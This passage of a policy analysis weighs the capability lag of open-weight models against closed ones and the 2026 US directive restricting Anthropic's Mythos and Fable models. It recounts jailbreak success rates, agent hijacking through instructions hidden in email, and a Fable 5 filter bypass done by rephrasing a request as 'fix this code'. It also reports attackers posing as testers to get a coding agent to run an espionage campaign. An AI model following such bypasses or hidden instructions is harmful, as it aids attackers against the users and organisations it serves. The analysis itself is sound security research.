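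### How researchers compute the lag

Researchers express such differences as time by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of technical people without security training to that of experts with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

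AISI considers the short tasks better evidence because it has more of them. Also, a model that gets stuck halfway through a simulated attack may be bad at planning a long job rather than at hacking. The type of task can matter a lot: DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of them.

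CAISI combines the results of many tests with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Each AI model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j. The chance that the model succeeds at the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. An extra 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that success rate to about 91%. By this method, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2 across all subjects, a lag of six months. Kimi K3's cyber estimate is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

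Other estimates are similar. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in general ability. On the research group Epoch AI's own index of general ability, the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch, estimates the lag of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest lag, 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as of 3 December. It puts Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind, so a customer who wanted an American open-weight model had to accept an older level of ability.

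Measuring open-weight models' lag in months does not show how much the best models improved in that time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps at the same pace.

### An open-weight match for Mythos 5

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, one of the two models that the June directive covered. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences, including real-time antivirus software and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one of them, Kimi K3.1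 Pro completed the attack three times in ten and Mythos 5 twice, a difference too small to show which is better.

A comparable model was available to download about five months after Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Five months is close to the 24-week head start that gave the best results in Landolt and colleagues' simulations, although those concerned an earlier pair of models. The directive took up less than three weeks of this time.

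The best closed models had meanwhile become more capable. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off.

### Tests of refusals

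CAISI's September 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models found the widest gap between Chinese and American safeguards. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that the most secure of the three complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted," though his own order nine months later gave foreigners a reason to think the same about relying on American AI.

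The American models in that evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives compliance rates of 5% to 12% for the American models and 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's. If gpt-oss was within the American range, as this account implies, an open-weight model can refuse about as reliably as a hosted one, at least until someone modifies it. The gap would then be due more to DeepSeek's training than to the publication of its models' weights.

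GLM-5.2 did better on some safeguard tests in 2026. It refused most of the 30 cyber requests in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI set, which had no openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

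The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

The wording of the requests probably explains why GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious questions and none of SaferAI's tasks. It seems to react more to a stated bad purpose than to the work itself. Criminals don't have to state their purpose, so the refusals in CAISI's first test offer little protection against them. Security teams also write exploits, to check whether a flaw is serious, and a model that refuses all such work is little use to them. Opus 4.7's record in SaferAI's test would therefore frustrate a hospital's security team, although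 it would reassure someone worried about criminals.

AISI's experience with other Chinese models was similar. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved reverse-engineering software, but complied after a few more attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and AISI "did not need to jailbreak or modify it" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

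Refusal rates also vary with the test. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026), which also covers Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, found that a model's safety depends on the language of the request, whether it includes images, and how testers score the answers. A refusal rate measured on English text may therefore be wrong for a customer who writes in Japanese and uploads photographs.

### Absent, weak and removable safeguards

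GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious cyber requests, so it is too simple to describe open-weight models as "lacking safety constraints". The 2025 DeepSeek models also had safeguards, but weak ones that a common jailbreak easily bypassed. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest to having no safeguards against hacking requests, though AISI's cyber tests cannot show how it responds to requests on other subjects, such as biological weapons.

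Users can also remove safeguards, even strong ones, from a model they have downloaded. CAISI did not test any altered copies of GLM-5.2, so it treats its results as a lower bound on misuse, showing only what people can get out of the model by asking. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such work cannot stop users from removing the safeguards once they have the weights.

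A model's safeguards also depend on who runs it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a private user might, and warned that results could differ on Z.ai's service. The table lists the main possibilities.

| How people use the model | Trained refusals | Filters on requests and answers | Outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its provider | Intact | Chosen by the provider | Yes, by the provider |
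| Open-weight model from a hosting company | Intact unless the host alters them | Only if the host adds them | Possible |
| Unaltered copy on the user's machines | Intact | Only if the user adds them | None |
| Altered copy on the user's machines | Weakened or gone | Only if the user adds them | None |

A Canadian company that downloads GLM-5.2 can add its own filters. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Such a filter can stop the company's employees or customers from misusing the model, but not criminals who download GLM-5.2 themselves, since they would leave the filter out. Critics who say that users have moved to a less safe model therefore need to say which row of the table those users moved to. A company that uses GLM through a careful American host may have more protection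 than one that uses a poorly guarded closed model.

Safeguards on hosted models can fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how a Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign by pretending to be testing defences. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from how people deploy and contain models, which measuring the model alone cannot capture.

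Repeated attempts can defeat a safeguard that rarely fails. If each attempt to jailbreak a hosted model had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 57% chance of at least one answer. Refusals alone would be a poor defence, and protection would depend largely on the provider noticing the failed attempts and closing the account. An attacker with a downloaded copy has no account to lose and can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

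### Risks and benefits for an honest user

An honest company has more reason to worry that criminals could turn its model against it than that the model would help criminals. An AI agent that reads email may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there, which security researchers call agent hijacking. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

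GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack than DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI gave it a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and none of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed models, which had their providers' filters switched on. This comparison is limited because it covers only one malicious task, delivered in one way, with five runs. Still, a firm that moved its agents from Claude to an unfiltered copy of GLM-5.2 probably became somewhat easier to attack, though it took far less risk than a firm that chose DeepSeek's 2025 models.

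Agents can also cause problems when no one is attacking them. Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises customers to set explicit limits. Companies that run the model themselves have to set these limits on their own.

In return, they keep control of their data and of the model. For a hospital with confidential records, that may matter more than a somewhat higher risk of hijacking. Outsiders can also study an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and some of AISI's safety research depends on access to weights. A foreign government can repeat CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 for itself, whereas testing an American model with its filters off requires the developer's help. Even with the weights, a model is hard to understand, because billions of numbers do not show directly what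 it will do.

### From refusals to harm

A refusal test measures how often a model agrees to help. That help leads to harm only if it is useful, the rest of the attack succeeds, and the attacker could not have done as well without the model. CAISI tries to measure part of this by checking how much relevant detail an answer contains. In its cyber and biology tests, jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But the biology test does not check whether answers are correct, so a model that confidently gives wrong instructions would look as dangerous as one that gives correct ones.

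An open-weight model's weaker ability can offset its greater willingness to comply with harmful requests, but only if the gap in ability is large enough. Suppose a hosted model complies with 8% of harmful requests and an open-weight model with 94%, as in CAISI's 2025 results. If half of the hosted model's answers work, 4% of requests produce something usable. The open-weight model would then do more damage unless fewer than about one in 23 of its answers worked. The gap in ability is much smaller than that on most of what ExploitBench measures, where Kimi K3 scored about two-fifths as much as the leading American models. The gap was total for arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 was willing to attempt but never achieved, so its lack of refusals made no difference to the worst outcome on those 41 flaws.

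Low prices can make up for low reliability. AISI calculates that, at list prices, one full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. By December, each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new ranges cost about $42. Against a real company, though, dozens of failed attempts would give defenders many chances to notice the attacker.

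*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee 2026), from Epoch AI, describes a test that was closer to a real attack. Mozilla, like other software makers, often publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A Firefox user could lose files from their computer just by visiting a prepared website.

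Lambert (2026), who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to set up such a website and bring victims to it before their browsers updated. In early October, Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the original Claude Mythos and that little had visibly changed in the month since GLM-5.3's weights came out. By 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by that view but was "nervous about it".

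## What incidents and security practitioners show about attackers and defenders

Laboratory tests show what a model could help someone do. Whether the June directive made democratic countries less safe also depends on how defenders were using the restricted models when they lost access, and on which models attackers use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. Eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase, joined at the launch, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. They looked for flaws to repair in their own products and in the open-source code those products rely on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source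 security groups. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw could have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 400 of them, along with 1,600 lesser bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Part of that increase may have come from Mozilla's engineers searching harder the second time, rather than from the model. All these figures come from Anthropic and its partners.

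On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements before it got access. The directive came ten days later, when some of the new members had probably barely started.

Countries outside the programme benefit from it too. When Microsoft or Cisco fixes a flaw in its software, customers in Toronto and Berlin can install the same update as customers in Chicago. All eleven launch partners are American, and much of the software that allied countries run comes from companies like these. An ally without access mainly loses the chance to search its own systems for flaws, such as a national phone network or the software behind a tax office.

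### What allied defenders lost

The best-known case is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which lost promised access to Mythos because of the directive but had not yet started using the model. Accounts of the case often overstate the access it had. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Glasswing. But an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure.

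After the directive, ENISA learned that it would not get access after all. European officials raised this with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, Euronews reported. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. An insider quoted in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* said the UK's AI Security Institute did not receive it either. Anthropic and the EU had been arguing over terms since late May, so ENISA would probably have waited part of this time even without the directive.

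Hong (2026), in *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*, names Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency among the reported South Korean members of Glasswing. They lost access to Mythos about ten days after joining, before they had put the model to practical use. Semafor reported that, as late as 26 June, foreign governments and companies did not know when their access would return. No published account gives the date the South Korean organisations got it back.

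Less is known about other allied members. Techzine lists NATO among the organisations in the programme, and FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model* reports that Japan's largest banks had also obtained access. Neither NATO nor the banks have said what they lost in June.

Some American members still had Mythos Preview after the directive, including Cisco and the industrial control security company Dragos, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said on 12 June that its other models were unaffected, so it is unclear why any foreign member would have lost Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not published its criteria. If it did withdraw Mythos Preview from foreign members, that part of their loss came from the company's caution, perhaps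 under government pressure, rather than from the order's published terms.

Nobody has published a count of the patches the shutdown delayed, or reported a break-in that investigators traced to it. The immediate harm to ENISA and the Korean members was probably small, given what they were doing with the model in early June and that they still had Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. For longer-standing members, the lack of figures is weaker evidence that the harm was small. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners initially had to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic relaxed that rule in May, but software companies usually wait up to 90 days before making a flaw public. A flaw that the shutdown kept a defender from finding in June would not appear in any record unless an attacker found it and somebody noticed.

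### What security practitioners argued

Within days, security professionals asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Their open letter, published on 14 or 15 June under the slogan "Free Fable", soon had 42 signatures, by iTnews' count in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The signatories included heads of security, chief executives and senior researchers from companies such as Sophos, Adobe, Zoom, NVIDIA and Veracode.

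The signatories accepted that models like Mythos can find flaws and write working exploits, but said other models they used every day could do the same, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. They expected Chinese open-weight models to trail by only months and thought the Chinese government probably had better ones in private. On this view, the directive took the best tools away from defenders without taking any from attackers. The signatories disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all, but they wanted any controls to involve scientific evaluation, transparency and democratic rule-making. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes a similar view from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who thinks some restrictions on frontier models may be warranted but wants clear rules for them.

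Katie Moussouris, one of the signatories, had better information than the rest because Anthropic had privately given her the paper on the Fable 5 bypass. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of flaws in their software, and she created Microsoft's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for such reports. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

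Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that no filter can remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. A test of a repair often has to trigger the original flaw to show that the old version fails and the new one does not. An attacker would start from the same test script. Her account supports the claim that this bypass revealed little, but it also shows why officials could see the same output as the start of an exploit. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the one exploit demonstration in the paper.

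Her second article, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, is about the stricter filter required for the model's return, which also catches some routine debugging. Moussouris argues that every American developer now has reason to over-filter to avoid a similar order, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. If so, the directive continued to affect defenders after Lutnick lifted it. The size of the effect is unknown, because Anthropic has not published how often the filter blocks harmless requests. In October the company expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply for three levels of access to models with fewer filters. This partly addresses her complaint, at least for teams with the time and credentials to apply.

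The signatories know how defenders work, and their evidence on that deserves weight, but they knew less about the government's reasons. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and wrote that her co-signatories had not read it. No signatory is known to have seen intelligence about who was trying to access the models.

Many of them also had something to gain. Security companies sell services that use these models, and NVIDIA, a member of Glasswing, sells the chips that run them. Moussouris's company earns money from handling the large number of flaw reports that AI produces, and she got the paper from the company whose product was under attack. But she also sits on a committee that advises the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising, so she had a reason to be polite.

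The letter has the same tension as the R Street Institute's argument. If other models are as good, losing these two for 18 days cannot have left anyone defenseless. Mozilla's experience suggests that the newer models find many more flaws, so the signatories' position is better supported for the particular flaws in the paper than for the models in general.

Practitioners do not oppose all restrictions. When Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners in April, the independent software developer Simon Willison thought the limit was justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). Unlike the directive, that limit selected people by the work they do.

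### What attackers have used

The best-documented large attack carried out mostly by an AI model is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used a hosted American model through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They posed as testers and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few decisions. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets.

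Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Nobody could have done this if the attackers had been running a model on their own machines. The outcome only partly supports the critics' view that supervised use is safer, because Anthropic acted after some of the break-ins had succeeded and could not stop the group from opening new accounts or switching to another model.

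The case is also evidence against using nationality to control access. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but the group gained access anyway. Unless the provider can verify every customer, an order that excludes foreigners won't stop a spy who hides their nationality. The June shutdown kept foreign intelligence services out only by cutting off every defender too.

Attacks with open-weight models are harder to find in public records. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that attackers had emailed to government officials. Once on a victim's computer, it used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands for collecting documents and details of the machine. CERT-UA attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The model contributed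 little, since any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance.

LameHug also shows that companies can sometimes supervise the use of open-weight models. The attackers' malware sent its requests to a copy of Qwen hosted through Hugging Face, a US company that could in principle have recorded and blocked the requests.

A month later the security company ESET reported PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock wrote its scripts with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, using software that lets people run models on their own machines. Researchers at New York University then said it was their experiment. PromptLock showed that such an attack was possible but had no known victims.

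Claude did far more for its attackers than Qwen did for LameHug's, but this is weak evidence that hosted models are more dangerous. The models were not equally capable in 2025, and the open-weight ones have since improved a great deal. The public record is also skewed toward hosted models, because their providers can see the requests, as Anthropic did in the espionage campaign. When attackers use a private copy of GLM to prepare an attack, no provider sees the requests, and investigators find only the result, such as a forged email or a working exploit, with no sign of what wrote it. Investigators identified the model in LameHug because the malware contained the instructions it would send. Known cases of AI misuse could therefore fall even as attacks through open-weight models rise, so public incident counts cannot show whether the June shutdown moved any attackers to them.

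In the cases that became public, the attackers had chosen their models long before June 2026, and none had lost a hosted model through an export control. The discussions of GLM-5.2 on Russian-language platforms, which the R Street Institute cites, do date from the relevant weeks, but they show interest in an unsupervised model among people who may never have paid for a supervised one. To link the shutdown to an attack, investigators would need a case where someone lost Fable 5, or stopped trusting hosted models, and then used an open-weight model to do something the hosted one would have blocked.

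### Whether open access strengthens rival models

The best reason to think that restriction makes democracies safer is distillation, in which a rival developer trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs. This takes a very large number of requests, which are easier to hide among ordinary ones when more people can use the stronger model. If the rival then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can download some of the original's ability without its filters or monitoring. In that case, wide access would help produce the open-weight models that worry critics of the controls, and a restriction that slowed distillation would protect even the countries it excluded.

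On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation in November.

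Sources quoted by Reuters disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and the US government has an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying. A lasting limit on access could lengthen the capability lag considerably if the official is right, but Chinese laboratories would keep most of their pace without American models if the other two are right.

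The filters on Fable 5 reduce what a laboratory can learn directly about hacking by distilling the model. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which Fable 5 offers to any paying customer. A laboratory that trained on Fable 5's ordinary programming answers might therefore also improve its own model's hacking ability without asking about exploits.

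The June directive was a poor test of this argument. Chinese companies had no official access to Claude, so any that distilled it were already disguising who they were. The shutdown was also too short to delay them much. Moussouris, who accepts that distillation has helped Chinese developers, says they carried on with GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was offline. She gives no evidence for this, but GPT-5.5 was available and the directive did not cover it.

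To slow distillation for longer, the US government would have to restrict foreign access to every frontier model and keep the restrictions in place, which would hurt legitimate foreign users most. Providers can look for distillation more directly by checking who is behind an account or watching for large numbers of similar requests. These measures also fail sometimes, but they let providers block a Chinese laboratory without blocking a Canadian hospital.

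Supporters of restriction can also cite Anthropic's own statements. On 22 May the company wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of Mythos-class models, and on 2 June it repeated that such safeguards did not yet exist. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch and tested the results for thousands of hours, and CAISI reportedly viewed the safeguards favourably. Still, an official who had read the June announcement had some reason to be alarmed when Amazon reported a bypass within days of the launch.

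### More flaws than anyone can fix

Anthropic's own figures from Glasswing suggest that both sides are only partly right to assume that a better model makes defenders safer, because someone still has to fix each flaw the model finds. The company used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers. The table shows its progress on the most serious flaws as of 22 May.

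| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, usually at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The reported flaws appear to include about 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive findings directly.)

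Maintainers had repaired one in seven of the serious flaws they knew about, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic points out that many of the reports were recent and that it probably misses some repairs, but concedes that it was adding to the work of already overloaded people.

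The backlog had not cleared by November, when the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total were fixed. The two counts may include flaws of different severity, so they do not show that repairs slowed down.

Losing the model for 18 days would have done little to delay open-source repairs, because maintainers already had hundreds of known flaws to fix and more discoveries would mostly have lengthened the queue. The loss would matter more to teams that also use the model to write repairs, as many Glasswing members do. It would also matter to anyone whose systems nobody had yet searched, such as the Korean companies.

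Companies that repair their own code move faster. Anthropic says customers used Claude Security, a scanning product then running on Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They did not have to persuade volunteers or wait for outside reports. Because the directive did not cover Anthropic's older models, companies abroad could continue this kind of work in June.

The backlog also weakens the case for using restrictions to buy time. On 2 June Anthropic expected other companies to have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot published the weights of one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in about five. Five months is just enough for the customary 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it, plus about two months for everyone to install the update, if the flaw is found and reported at the very start. The other flaws are still unpatched when attackers can download a model capable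 of finding them again.

The last stage is often the hardest for the understaffed hospitals and utilities that Ee and Kraprayoon worry about. A hospital may have to test an update on machines that it cannot easily switch off, and access to Mythos does not give it the staff to do this.

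## What happened when access to other technologies was restricted

The June shutdown was short and affected every country at once, so it is weak evidence of how people respond when they lose a technology. Some earlier restrictions lasted for years, and others did not apply to neighbouring countries, which researchers could use for comparison.

People who lose access can evade the restriction, wait for it to end, or switch to something else. Only a switch to an open-weight model supports the critics' argument. Someone who evades the restriction still uses a hosted model that the provider can monitor.

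### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and Italians regained access four weeks later. Because people in nearby countries kept their access, economists could compare how programmers' work changed in Italy and elsewhere. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

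*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear change.

A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 users over four working days on either side of the block and found no significant effect on overall output, but Italians closed about a third fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Less experienced users produced slightly more than before, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

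*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and reached a different result from Kreitmeir and Raschky. Italian output fell by 6.4% during Italy's ChatGPT block and returned to normal afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. The longer study period cannot explain the whole disagreement, because output was already down by about 8% in the first week. The studies also measured output differently. Bonabi and colleagues counted actions, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user had done anything that day.

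Some Italians evidently tried to get round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose suddenly, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They had no data on actual VPN use, so they could not tell how many people reached ChatGPT this way. They also note that many employers forbid such tools on work computers.

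The evidence on whether people switched to other tools is more limited. The studies disagree about whether Italians could use other chatbots at the time, but GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, stayed available. To check whether people had moved to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects written only in languages that Copilot fully supported, where output fell by 5.2%, with projects written only in other languages, where it fell by 8.5%. They concluded that there had been no substantial switch. Switching would produce a smaller fall in the Copilot-supported projects, as they found, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so a modest move to Copilot remains possible.

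### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not allow people in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries to use ChatGPT. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether scientists there used it anyway. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", so the researchers trained a classifier on abstracts of scientific papers before and after ChatGPT had polished them. They then ran it on preprints, which scientists post online before a journal publishes them.

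By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. It wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts posted before ChatGPT existed, but these false alarms were about equally common in both groups. Few Chinese scientists could have been using a legal local chatbot instead, since Baidu's Ernie Bot opened to the general public only at the end of that month.

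The block failed to keep scientists out, but the figures do not show how many would have used ChatGPT without it. Scientists who have to publish in a foreign language gain more from a writing assistant, so demand may have been higher in China. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found no sign that the block reduced use. However, more than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so this mostly compares China with its neighbours. Scientists may also be better than other workers at getting around a block, or more eager to try.

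Within months of ChatGPT's launch, people in blocked countries could buy ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes the market that grew out of this, in which unofficial resellers offer frontier models at a discount to customers in any region. The provider sees the reseller's account but knows nothing about the customer using it. Some resellers also misstate which model they are selling.

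### OpenAI's cut-off of China

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block their API traffic starting on 9 July. It had never officially served the country, but many Chinese start-ups had built products on its models. According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI's only explanation was that it was taking "additional steps" against traffic from regions it did not support.

Within a day, Chinese companies were trying to win over these developers. Baidu offered to move them to its Ernie models for free and give them extra tokens to match their OpenAI usage. Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens and Zhipu 150 million, according to TechNode (2024). Two years later, the GLM-5.2 model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, benefited from similar timing.

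It is unclear how many developers accepted the free offers. Lu writes in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that moving an application from one model to another had been expensive, and the offers were meant to address this. A Chinese technology outlet estimated that local models could replace OpenAI's in 80% of common uses, but did not explain how it reached that figure. Developers on social media doubted that local models were ready. Lu adds that people who put up with VPNs, resellers and unstable connections to reach OpenAI's models must have thought them much better than local ones.

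Many developers did not need to switch. All seven whom Jiang spoke to on the first full day of the block were still using OpenAI's models through VPNs or other companies' services (*As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs*). Businesses also had a legal route, because Microsoft's cloud service in China continued to offer OpenAI's models (Liu and Osawa, *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China*). On the day many developers learned of the cut-off, Microsoft published instructions for moving to its service.

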